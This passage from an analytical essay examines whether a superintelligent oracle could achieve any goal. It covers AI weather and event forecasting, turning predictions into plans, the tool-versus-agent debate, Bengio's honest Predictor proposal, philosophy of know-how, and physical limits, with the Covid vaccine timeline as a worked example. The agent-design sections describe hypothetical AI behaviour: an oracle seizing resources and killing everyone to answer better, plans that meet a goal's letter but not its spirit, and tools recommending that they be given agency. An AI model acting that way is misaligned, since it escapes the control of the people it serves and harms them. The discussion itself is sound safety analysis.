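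AI has brought forecasts closer to this limit. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model that the company presented in *Nature* in August 2026. In the company's tests on tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind pattern were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Progress of this size had previously taken about ten years.

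The model did well again in October 2026, when Hurricane Isaias struck Florida. As Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin. This result agrees with the averages, though a single storm is weak evidence.

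The model generates 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm rather than one certain answer, and forecasters can use them to estimate the probability of, for example, hurricane-force winds in a given town. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center, who warns that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Specialists at the centre decide which models best capture a storm and combine them. They also study live aircraft and satellite data to work out what the storm is doing now.

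AI weather models may owe part of their accuracy to leaving out some of the atmosphere's chaos. In the real atmosphere, errors in the smallest details grow fastest and then spread to larger scales. The horizon formula assumes a single rate of growth, so it overstates how much very precise measurements extend a forecast. If the first halving of the error added a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter of a day, and so on, even perfect instruments could add no more than two days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

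Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models are chaotic but do not show the butterfly effect, because tiny errors in them grow no faster than larger ones. The researchers attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. A model can learn the average effect of these processes on large-scale weather without reproducing the fast-growing errors they cause. The researchers compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI model that predicts the weather in repeated steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

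Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained AI models to reconstruct earlier weather from later weather. One of these remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward-running counterpart. Laplace's intelligence would have seen the past as clearly as the future. In the atmosphere, friction and mixing smooth out differences, so reconstructing earlier weather means recovering details that have almost disappeared.

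The two-week limit may be too low. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, another AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times, the average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and measurable skill remained at 33 days. The researchers needed to know the outcome to find the right starting conditions, so these were not real forecasts. But they suggest that a model given the right description of today's large-scale weather could predict most of the next month.

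It is less clear whether that description would be a truer picture of the atmosphere. When the researchers gave GraphCast's adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, on the fourth day. Some of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then got similar improvements by adjusting GraphCast itself and leaving the starting conditions alone. When they accepted only changes to the starting conditions that helped both models, the gap between the models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%.

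A superintelligence might therefore forecast daily weather for a month instead of two weeks, but it would still reach a limit. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that no model of any design can skilfully forecast the exact state of large weather systems once the initial errors have grown as large as the weather's normal variation. Slower parts of the climate, such as the oceans, allow some longer-range forecasts of general conditions, but not of whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

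### Political and economic events

Nobody knows the equations that govern elections or wars, so nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for them. People, unlike storms, may also react to a forecast. The best available evidence comes from contests between AI systems and expert human forecasters.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought chance limits the accuracy of such forecasts, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit.

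In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested leading AI models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored for accuracy. The models appeared to beat the site's general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

Since 2024, Metaculus has also run regular tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means a tie.

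| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But these tournaments are too small to detect slight differences in skill. In the spring, the teams had only 99 questions in common. The best individual professionals also remain ahead, as four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer. The small gap between the teams also depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

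A second comparison also suggests a near tie, but its evidence is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

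Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects the odds. The forecasters see the price before they answer, so they can score well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August and found none that had demonstrably beaten the price. A high score on these questions is therefore poor evidence that an AI system can forecast well without help from the market.

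The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges that they are now close to top human performance. He has an interest in that conclusion because he has been working with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results also support it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has drawn roughly level with the experts without clearly overtaking them, but it is too early to call it correct. The bot team went from 20 points behind to almost level in about a year. A tie could mean either that both teams are near the limit of what anyone can predict or that the bots are still improving and will overtake the experts. If bots stay level with experts for several years while AI improves at other tasks, that would be good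 evidence for a limit. Even without overtaking the experts, AI could make good forecasts far more common, since a program can answer thousands of questions in the time a team of professionals needs for a few dozen.

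## How answers become plans

A forecast becomes advice once it covers what would happen if someone acted differently. This is why step 2 of the four-step inference, which turns the question "How do I bring about G?" into a plan for G, is the strongest part of the argument. It requires only a machine that can compare the likely results of the actions people might take.

### From predictions to actions

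Suppose a driver has to reach an airport by nine o'clock and can ask an oracle about the roads. The oracle gives a 70% chance of arriving on time over the bridge and an 85% chance by the ring road, so the driver takes the ring road. Ten minutes later the driver sees that an accident has closed two lanes, and asks again. The oracle now gives a 40% chance by the ring road and a 75% chance by a side road, so the driver takes the side road.

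The oracle has only answered questions. But the driver has followed a procedure that a short computer program could follow instead:

1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, ask the oracle how likely each outcome would be if someone took it.
3. Give each outcome a score that reflects the goal, and work out each action's average score, weighted by those probabilities.
4. Take the action with the highest average.
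5. Observe what happens, tell the oracle, and go back to the beginning.

In symbols, the program picks the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ P(o | h, do(a)) · U(o)

The sum runs over every possible outcome o. U(o) is the outcome's score, h is everything observed so far, and P(o | h, do(a)) is the probability of o, given h, if someone takes action a. For the driver, U is 1 for arriving by nine and 0 for arriving later, so the sum is the probability of arriving on time.

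The oracle and this program form an agent when they are connected to a car's steering and brakes. The oracle works as it did before, and the program adds a goal and a rule for choosing, neither of which takes much intelligence.

The "do" in the formula means that the oracle must predict what an action would cause, not just what tends to happen to people who take it. Suppose that most people who use the ring road live far from the airport and often arrive late. An oracle that reported only how often ring-road drivers are on time would make the road look slow, even if it were the fastest route from this driver's house. A machine could therefore be very good at predicting what people will observe and still give bad advice about what to do.

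Developers have turned language models, which predict text, into agents in much this way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the change as a move "from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention". It credits a method called ReAct with making the move explicit. In ReAct, the model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a search, and receives the result before writing more. The review calls this loop "easy to draw and hard to validate", because the model has to choose sensible intermediate goals, detect when an observation is incomplete or deliberately misleading, and stop for the right reason.

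### A plan from yes-or-no answers

Asking about every sequence of actions soon becomes impossible. Someone who chooses among ten actions twenty times in a row faces 10^20 possible sequences. An oracle that could name the best sequence, or even one that could only answer yes or no, would solve this problem.

Suppose that a plan takes up 1,000 bits, each a 0 or a 1. That is enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. There are 2^1000 possible strings of this length, far too many to ask about one by one. But someone could spell out a plan like this:

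1. Ask "Is there a working plan of 1,000 bits?" If the answer is no, stop.
2. If the answer is yes, ask "Does a working plan begin with 0?" If so, write down 0. If not, write down 1, because a working plan exists and it must begin with something.
3. Suppose that the first bit was 0. Ask "Does a working plan begin with 00?" If so, write down another 0. If not, write down 1.
4. Carry on in the same way until there are 1,000 bits on the page.

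At every stage, at least one working plan begins with the bits written so far, so the complete string of 1,000 bits is a working plan. The oracle has to answer only 1,001 questions to produce it, because each answer after the first halves the number of candidates, and 1,000 halvings reduce 2^1000 to one.

This method can also find longer plans, because doubling a plan's length squares the number of candidates but only doubles the number of questions. A plan of 300,000 characters, or about 100 pages, would take about 2.4 million questions, and a program that asked one every second would finish in four weeks. Computer scientists use the same method to show that, for many problems, finding a solution is not much harder than telling whether one exists.

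The trick doesn't make planning easy, because all the difficulty remains in answering the questions. "Does a working plan begin with 0?" is a question about 2^999 different strings, and an oracle can answer it reliably only if it can tell whether any of them describes a plan that would succeed. Since most outcomes are uncertain, "working" would also have to mean something like "at least 90% likely to succeed".

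The answers would also have to be extremely reliable. If the oracle had an independent 0.1% chance of error on each question, it would get all 1,001 right only about 37% of the time. The asker could catch some mistakes by asking about both possibilities at each stage. If the oracle says that a working plan exists, but that none begins with 0 and none begins with 1, at least one of those answers is wrong.

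### Goals that no plan can reach

Some goals are out of the asker's reach, so the oracle might correctly answer no to the first question. Step 2 is therefore true only of feasible goals, meaning those that some sequence of available actions would achieve from the present situation.

This correction makes the conclusion much weaker. Omnipotence would cover everything possible, and many possible things are not feasible. People could probably travel to Mars one day, but a tourist in Paris tonight can't get there by morning. Feasibility also depends on who is asking. A mayor may be able to halve a city's traffic deaths when an ordinary resident can't, so the same oracle could correctly give the mayor a plan and tell the resident that no plan would work.

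A correct "no" can still be very useful. It would have saved alchemists centuries of trying to turn lead into gold by heating and mixing. The asker can then ask what would have to change for the goal to become feasible, and whether anyone could change it.

A goal can become impossible while someone is pursuing it. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, studies oracles that can act on their surroundings, for example by editing files, and calls this danger "goal loss". An agent trying to repair a damaged database might delete the only good copy. Wang points out that if an oracle only answers questions, one more question is usually enough to recover from a wrong answer. After an irreversible action, further questions may not help. If every route to a goal included ten steps that each carried a separate 5% risk of making the goal permanently impossible, the chance of success could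 not exceed about 60%, however many questions the agent asked.

### Asking the right question

The asker also has to say what the goal is. The forum post *Tools versus agents* imagines someone asking an AI how to prevent human suffering and getting two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Both answer the question, and a program that scored them only by the amount of suffering left would not rank the second higher.

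*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares this difficulty with drafting a law that has no loopholes. People who would gain from evading a law often work hard to obey its letter but not its spirit. A machine that searches hard for high-scoring plans could likewise find one that fits what the asker wrote but not what the asker meant. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone could formally state the difference between right and wrong conduct without listing every case.

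An oracle could help with this problem as well as cause it. Before acting on a plan, the asker could ask whether anyone would die, who would object, and what they themselves would regret a year later. A machine that understood people well might answer these questions better than the asker's friends, but the asker would still have to think to ask them.

Some of the most valuable questions don't occur to anyone. In 1840, a hospital director worried about deaths from fever might have asked an oracle how best to air the wards. The oracle could have given a perfect answer about windows without mentioning that doctors should wash their hands. The director could have asked "What should we do differently?", but then the oracle would have had to judge what mattered to the hospital and how much. LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI* calls a machine that answers such broad questions an "advisor" and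 says that building a safe one would be as hard as building an AI that shares human values.

The broadest question is what people ought to ask. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an oracle that could answer it would hardly need anyone to ask it questions. Until someone builds such an oracle, a person or a program has to ask the questions, so an oracle that could explain how to end malaria would do nothing about the disease until somebody asked.

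### Tools and agents

*Dreams of Friendliness* replied to people who thought that a superintelligence could just answer questions and would therefore need no goals. Yudkowsky argued that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It would have to decide what information to gather, which methods to try, and which of countless possible replies to give. In his view, even telling someone the time involves goals, but people don't notice that they wanted to answer, or that they could do so only by looking at a watch they had once decided to buy.

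According to LessWrong, an oracle with the goal of answering correctly might convert everything around it into computers, killing everyone in the process, because more computing power would help it find correct answers.

An oracle's selecting its answers isn't enough to support that conclusion. A pocket calculator selects one correct answer out of billions of possible ones, and it doesn't try to acquire a bigger processor. Yudkowsky could respond that a superintelligence would have to plan how to think, while a calculator never does. That distinction is reasonable, but planning a calculation is different from planning to change the world outside the computer. His argument is much stronger for an oracle that chooses its own experiments, because running an experiment is already an action.

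In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that critics of oracles had overlooked a simpler kind of machine. He made the argument in an essay criticising the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, since it has no goal that a trick would serve.

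Karnofsky called this a "tool" and compared its instructions with an agent's. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose which kind to build. A tool that needs more data can explain what to collect and why, and leave the collecting to people. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work this way and that people should expect it to.

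Karnofsky's two sets of instructions also show how little separates a tool from an agent. Anyone who can run the calculation can replace "summarise" with "execute", which is what the loop does. The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool might recommend this change. If someone asks for the best plan that uses the resources they have, the AI will usually be an especially powerful one of those resources, so the best plan may well involve letting the AI carry it out.

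Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools, one of which is economic. People who ask for directions to the airport want to get there, and a self-driving car takes them without any work on their part. A person who has to approve every step also slows the process. If that person accounts for half of the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square.

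Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a machine better at answering. A machine that can choose which data to study, how long to think about each problem and which experiment to run next will learn faster than one that must take what it is given. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent is never worse at answering than a tool. An agent can always choose only to answer, exactly as the tool would, and it can do better whenever some other action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful. It also compares only performance, so a person could accept it and still prefer the tool as safer.

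Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) accepted that agents would be more powerful but drew the opposite conclusion. Byrnes argued that however good the safe designs become, someone will always be able to gain an advantage with a less safe one. Societies will therefore have to agree to stop somewhere, and Byrnes thought oracles were the best place. A rule that a general AI may only display pixels on a screen is easy to state, and outside auditors might be able to check it, whereas a rule about how much an agent may affect the world would be much vaguer. A rogue employee could also remove an agent's restrictions more easily than turn an oracle into an agent, though Byrnes admitted that the latter might not be hard either.

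Byrnes assumed that someone could build an honest oracle, and offered the argument with "low confidence". In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contained some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. A commenter had objected that companies and armies have strong reasons to let machines act faster than people can follow, and that a human who stays formally in charge may make little difference.

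Events have partly supported both Karnofsky and Gwern. In a later online discussion, *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction*, one participant was surprised that AI models had become so general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". That fits Karnofsky's claim that a general question-answerer need not be an agent. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues report that by 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on agents that could plan and act across almost every kind of task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains this much as Gwern does, by saying that users want agents. It adds that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends this.

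### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the most detailed recent attempt to keep answering separate from acting. In a 2025 paper, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give the probability that an answer is true. The system could help researchers make discoveries, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more intelligent AIs safely. Bengio and his colleagues also dispute part of Gwern's case, arguing that people can use such probabilities to design good experiments without an agent.

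A second paper followed in the summer of 2026, from Bengio's nonprofit organisation LawZero. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish between predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence what happens. Their proposed Predictor would estimate how probable a statement is, given its data and its starting assumptions. Two features of its training are meant to stop it from acquiring goals:

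- The training data would separate "someone claimed that X" from "X is true". The Predictor would then treat a person's boast, threat or lie as something to explain rather than something to imitate.
- Training would never reward the Predictor for what its answers bring about. It would be graded only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data.

Separate code would then use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the odds of some harm that people had specified in advance. It would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

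Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount in spite of this check:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained, randomly generated Predictors were sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

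The proof is only a few lines long, but it is hard to show that C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot could badly harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a group would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

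Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Real mistakes could easily be correlated, since a Predictor that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation might miss it 10,000 times. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Experiments could show that R is too large, but could not by themselves show that it is small enough.

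The result also depends on the data and starting assumptions being neutral, and on the ideal answers identifying the relevant dangers. The paper sets out what the system for labelling claims and facts must do, but does not supply a finished system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover unintended one-off mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

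It also leaves out agents that contain the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and LawZero is itself researching such extensions. The code that checks each answer already works like a single turn of the loop. It compares the likely results of two actions, answering and staying silent, and chooses between them according to a goal that people wrote. Someone who replaced "avoid this harm" with "win this election" and added more actions would have an agent with a very different purpose, even if the Predictor remained honest.

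Part of the remaining disagreement is over the word "agent". Wang counts an oracle as agentic if it can pursue a goal on its own or has access to an environment, even read-only access to a collection of files. Bengio and colleagues reserve the word for a system that selects its outputs to achieve goals. They accept that a Predictor's answers have effects, and they want it to forecast those effects accurately without favouring any of them. By their standard, a chatbot rewarded for answers that users like is already at risk of becoming an agent, even if it can only write.

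## Why knowing a plan is not the same as carrying it out

An honest Predictor could tell people which plan would work, but somebody would still have to carry it out. Step 3 of the four-step inference assumes that whoever has a correct plan for a goal can achieve it. *Knowing How* (Cath, 2019) recounts a counterexample from the philosopher Paul Snowdon, who imagined an explosion that destroys all the sugar in the world. Cooks would still remember the recipe for Christmas pudding, but none of them could make one.

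### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something is just knowing facts. If it is, an oracle could perhaps teach anyone to do anything by stating the right facts.

Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing a plan is not the same as carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that he thought no list of truths could turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one. A player who has memorised a thousand maxims still has to pick the right one and apply it to the position on the board, and may do so well or badly. If doing it well meant knowing a further truth, the player would have to apply that truth too, and so on without end. Ryle's critics reply that people apply much of what they know automatically. For example, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without first considering the fact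 that this opens the door.

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the view Ryle had attacked, starting from grammar. Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows a fact that answers the question "Where can I find one?" Likewise, they argued, she knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows is a way she could swim.

This theory has an obvious difficulty. Suppose a swimming teacher points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "You could swim like that too." The beginner now knows a correct answer to "How could I swim?" but would still drown in deep water. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the beginner must think of this way of swimming in a practical manner, which takes more than watching. Critics find this condition obscure. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify it by comparing practical thinking to a computer program,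 which breaks a task into steps the machine can already perform.

If Pavese is right, an oracle would have to fit its plan to the person who asked. "Remove the appendix" might be a usable instruction for a surgeon, but a passer-by would need much more detail, and no text could give them the manual skill that comes from practice.

Software can acquire skills more easily than people can. Each trainee surgeon has to practise for years, but Genewein and colleagues point out that people can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned. One machine's practice could therefore benefit thousands of others, though each would still need suitable equipment, such as a robot arm to perform surgery.

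### The pianist and the ski instructor

Stanley and Williamson thought that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. They imagined a master pianist who loses both arms in an accident, and they held that she still knows how to play but is no longer able to.

They also mentioned a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt that he can't perform. *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker, 2024) discusses a fuller version, in which the instructor, Pat, has taught difficult stunts for twenty years. Some of his students have competed in the Olympics, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. When researchers described Pat to 190 people, 81% judged that he knows how to do the stunts and is unable to do them.

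Barker thinks this judgement confuses two kinds of knowledge. Pat knows how *one* does the stunts, but not how *he* could do them. Barker argues that if the knowledge needed to teach the stunts were enough, a scientist who had never skied but knew exactly which muscles to contract would also know how to do them, which seems wrong. Barker concludes that know-how, in the sense that matters to this debate, requires ability.

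The same ambiguity affects step 2. An oracle that described how a well-funded laboratory could cure a disease would be answering "How could someone bring about G?", but not a patient's question, "How do I bring about G?"

Katherine Hawley proposed that knowing how to do something implies reliable success only in suitable circumstances, usually normal ones. A pianist without arms would succeed if she had them, and cooks without sugar would succeed if they had some. The proposal works less well for Louis, a mathematician who knows a method for finding any digit of π but would have to be superhuman to reach one extremely far along. A fast computer could get much further with the same method, so some gaps between know-how and ability close as machines improve.

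Step 3 fails whether or not know-how requires ability. If it doesn't, someone can know how to do something and still be unable to do it, like the pianist. If it does, stating facts is not enough to provide know-how, as the swimming lesson shows. Hawley's proposal is compatible with both points, because someone who has a plan may not be in the circumstances in which it would succeed.

Someone can also be able to do something without knowing how. In another of Hawley's examples, Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to. She thinks her smoking does it, but he actually dislikes her habit of tapping the cigarette packet. People and machines can be effective without understanding why, so a lack of knowledge doesn't always limit what a system can do.

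### Recipes and complete plans

In the four-step inference, "plan" can mean either a recipe, which describes what would work for someone who had the ingredients, or a complete plan, which starts from the asker's present situation and includes getting the ingredients.

An oracle could supply recipes for a great many goals, but some of the people who received them could not use them. If a complete plan is correct, and its holder can and will take every step, then step 3 is close to true, but only feasible goals have complete plans. The inference looks convincing when a reader switches from recipes in step 2, which are easy to supply, to complete plans in step 3, which nearly guarantee success.

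To build a bridge from a perfect set of drawings, for example, a town would need:

- materials, such as steel and concrete
- energy to make the materials, move them and lift them
- time, since concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength
- instruments, such as cranes and surveying equipment
- legal authority to build on the land
- cooperation from workers, lenders and people who live nearby

More knowledge can reduce most of these requirements. A better design might use half the steel, and a better schedule might finish the bridge a year sooner, but the town would still have to build it.

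### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Some requirements come from nature and would constrain any builder. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on an artificial superintelligence, including the limits of logic, computation and measurement that apply to answering questions.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Information cannot travel faster than light. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle). There are also maximums for the speed of computation (Bremermann's limit) and for the information that fits in a finite space with finite energy (the Bekenstein bound). |
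| Real time | The physical world runs at its own pace. Experiments take as long as they take unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them, which is difficult for weather, living things, economies and societies. Large simulations take time too. |
| Physical manipulation | Some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot exist in a finite space or with finite energy. Building the others takes time, energy and materials. |
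| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit both prediction and control. |
| Complexity theory | Some problems may take too much computation to solve in practice. These limits often concern the worst cases, and approximate solutions often need far less. |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem limit what anyone can compute or prove. |

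Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, simulating whole human brains, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and its biodiversity.

We can conclude little about what advanced AI could do from the physical limits on computation. At room temperature, Landauer's principle requires about 3 × 10^(−21) joules to erase one bit, so one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find a treatment for ageing, so nobody can use this limit to show that the search would take too much energy. The limits on experiments and construction are likely to matter much sooner.

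The table also omits human institutions. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that laws, regulations, and the equipment through which AI acts on the world will matter greatly, but they leave them out of their analysis. In medicine, these factors can be as important as the biology.

### A vaccine designed in two days

The American company Moderna and government scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine two days after China published the virus's genetic sequence. Moderna (2020) gives the dates up to the first injection. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper from German and Austrian allergy societies, gives the months when the later trials began.

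| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Scientists finalise the vaccine's design |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for a trial |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| May | A second, dose-finding trial begins |
| July | The main trial begins |
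| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the vaccine for emergency use |

*FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine* (Mezher, 2020) gives the final date. Moderna's was the second Covid-19 vaccine that the US authorised, a week after the FDA authorised the one from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December (FDA, 2020).

The design was ready 340 days before the authorisation. A machine that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days. But designing the vaccine that quickly depended on years of earlier work. Since December 2015, Moderna had run nine trials of similar vaccines, with more than 2,000 volunteers. Without that experience, the company could hardly have moved so quickly from a sequence to a trial.

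Biology accounted for part of the wait. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of these vaccines, 30,420 volunteers in the main trial received either the vaccine or a placebo, in two doses 28 days apart. Only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose counted, so each volunteer had to be in the trial for at least six weeks before an illness could count.

The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was roughly

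1 − 11/185 ≈ 0.94

or 94%. Without enough infections, the researchers could not have calculated this number reliably, however well they understood the vaccine's design.

Manufacturing also caused delays. Moderna took 25 days to make the first small batch and another 17 to test and ship it. Producing enough for a country was much harder. The US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes shortages of factories, supplies and trained staff. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that normally shipped within a week. By 31 January 2021, the companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses, enough to give about 32 million people two each. They managed this only because they had begun large-scale production during the trials, before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

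Meeting regulatory requirements also took time, even though regulators let companies combine or overlap trial phases that they would normally run one after another. The FDA recommended following volunteers for a median of at least two months (Krause and Gruber, 2020, *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*). The agency then took three weeks to decide on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*).

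These delays overlapped, so adding them together would overstate the total. It is also hard to separate the delays caused by biology from those caused by rules. Researchers could have collected infections faster by deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus, but that would have raised serious ethical objections. Rules required the two-month follow-up because side effects might take weeks to appear.

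Much of the delay was spent finding out whether the plan was correct. An omniscient oracle would have known on 13 January, without a trial, that the vaccine worked. It would still have needed factories, and regulators would still have needed a reason to believe the oracle. So the example counts against step 1 as well as step 3. A real superintelligence might shorten the trials by predicting side effects more accurately, or design a vaccine that ordinary factories could produce, but people would have to test its predictions before they knew how far to trust them.

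AI-designed drugs have faced the same wait. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose on average among those on the highest dose and fell among those on the placebo. The results were encouraging evidence that AI can help find a useful drug, but the trial was too small and short to show whether patients would live longer. Finding that out requires a larger, longer trial, however quickly AI can design new drugs.

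### How much more intelligence would help

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading all existing scientific literature and thinking about it. Cells grow at their own speed, and experiments on them take days, months or years. He also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

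Kelly thinks simulations do not remove the problem. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone has to check it against reality. He reasons that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body itself.

Kelly is right that many discoveries need new observations, but his claim about physicists goes too far. Smarter physicists could find patterns in old data, spot mistakes in accepted theories and design a cheaper collider. The AI system AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured, then predicted many others that nobody had. Its success depended on decades of experiments, but it did not need a new one for each prediction. Leaving things out also makes simulations useful, as with AI weather models.

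Kelly accepts that AI could speed up discovery considerably. He objects to the idea of instant results, so his argument is much stronger against the claim that AI could cure cancer in a day than against the claim that it could do so in ten years.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more optimistic in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a bit more intelligence adds when other things are in short supply. Data and time for experiments might run short, and chaos, laws, human habits and physics can also get in the way. Amodei thought that very capable AI would find ways around many of these obstacles over time, and guessed that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

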